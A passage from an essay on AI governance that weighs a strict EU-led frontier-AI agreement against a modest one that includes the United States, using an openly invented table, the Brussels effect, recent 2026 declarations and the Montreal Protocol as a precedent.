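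Whether a strict or a modest agreement is better for AI depends on how much of the danger each one covers. Suppose American developers create 80 per cent of the danger from frontier models and other signatories' developers create the rest. A strict standard removes 80 per cent of the danger from the models that developers apply it to, and a modest one removes 40 per cent. Suppose also that half of the danger from American developers comes from models they sell in Europe, and that they may apply the strict standard to those models everywhere.

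| Agreement | Danger removed |
|---|---|
| Strict, without the US, and American companies ignore it | 16% |
| Modest, with the US | 40% |
| Strict, without the US, but American companies follow it for models they sell in Europe | 48% |
| Modest for everyone, with the strict standard kept for models sold in Europe | 64% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the Brussels effect matters to this choice. If it works, the EU can protect people from many American models even if the United States doesn't sign. Otherwise, the modest agreement removes more than twice as much danger as the strict one. Market access gives Europe little influence over models that companies only use internally, so American membership is worth much more for those models.

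A modest standard must change what developers do. If it required only a published framework and a risk assessment, which the largest developers already produce, it might barely reduce the danger, and even the strict agreement that American companies ignored would be better. A broad agreement can easily end up this weak. The declaration from Britain's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park was, according to Ritchie and colleagues, the first major international statement on AI safety that both the United States and China signed, but it placed no binding duties on developers.

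The two texts of late 2026 show part of the same trade-off. No frontier developer signed the September call, which demands mandatory testing. Several signed the Paris Call, and this wider membership made it weaker than the September call on outside evaluation. But the Paris Call is stronger on shutting models down, which the September call does not mention.

The best result in the table requires the EU to keep its own law while joining a modest agreement. That is possible if the agreement sets a minimum, as the Space Station's "meet or exceed" rule does, but not if Washington demands looser European rules in return for joining. The EU seems to think its bargaining position has improved. Uuk summarised a *Financial Times* report that Brussels renewed its push for a global pact after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, though Commission president Ursula von der Leyen warned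 that working with Congress would take time.

Members of a shared project could not combine standards this way as easily, because they would be building the same model. A US-led project would need a standard that the US government accepted, and the other members could apply stricter rules only to their own use of the finished model. If the standard were modest, the main question for them would be whether they could raise it later.

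The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is an encouraging example. In 1987 its members agreed only to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century. Within five years they had agreed to end almost all use in rich countries by 1996. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and it let a large majority of members tighten the limits on chemicals it already covered for everyone. Under a unanimity rule, the least willing member could have kept the original limits in place, as Underdal's law predicts.
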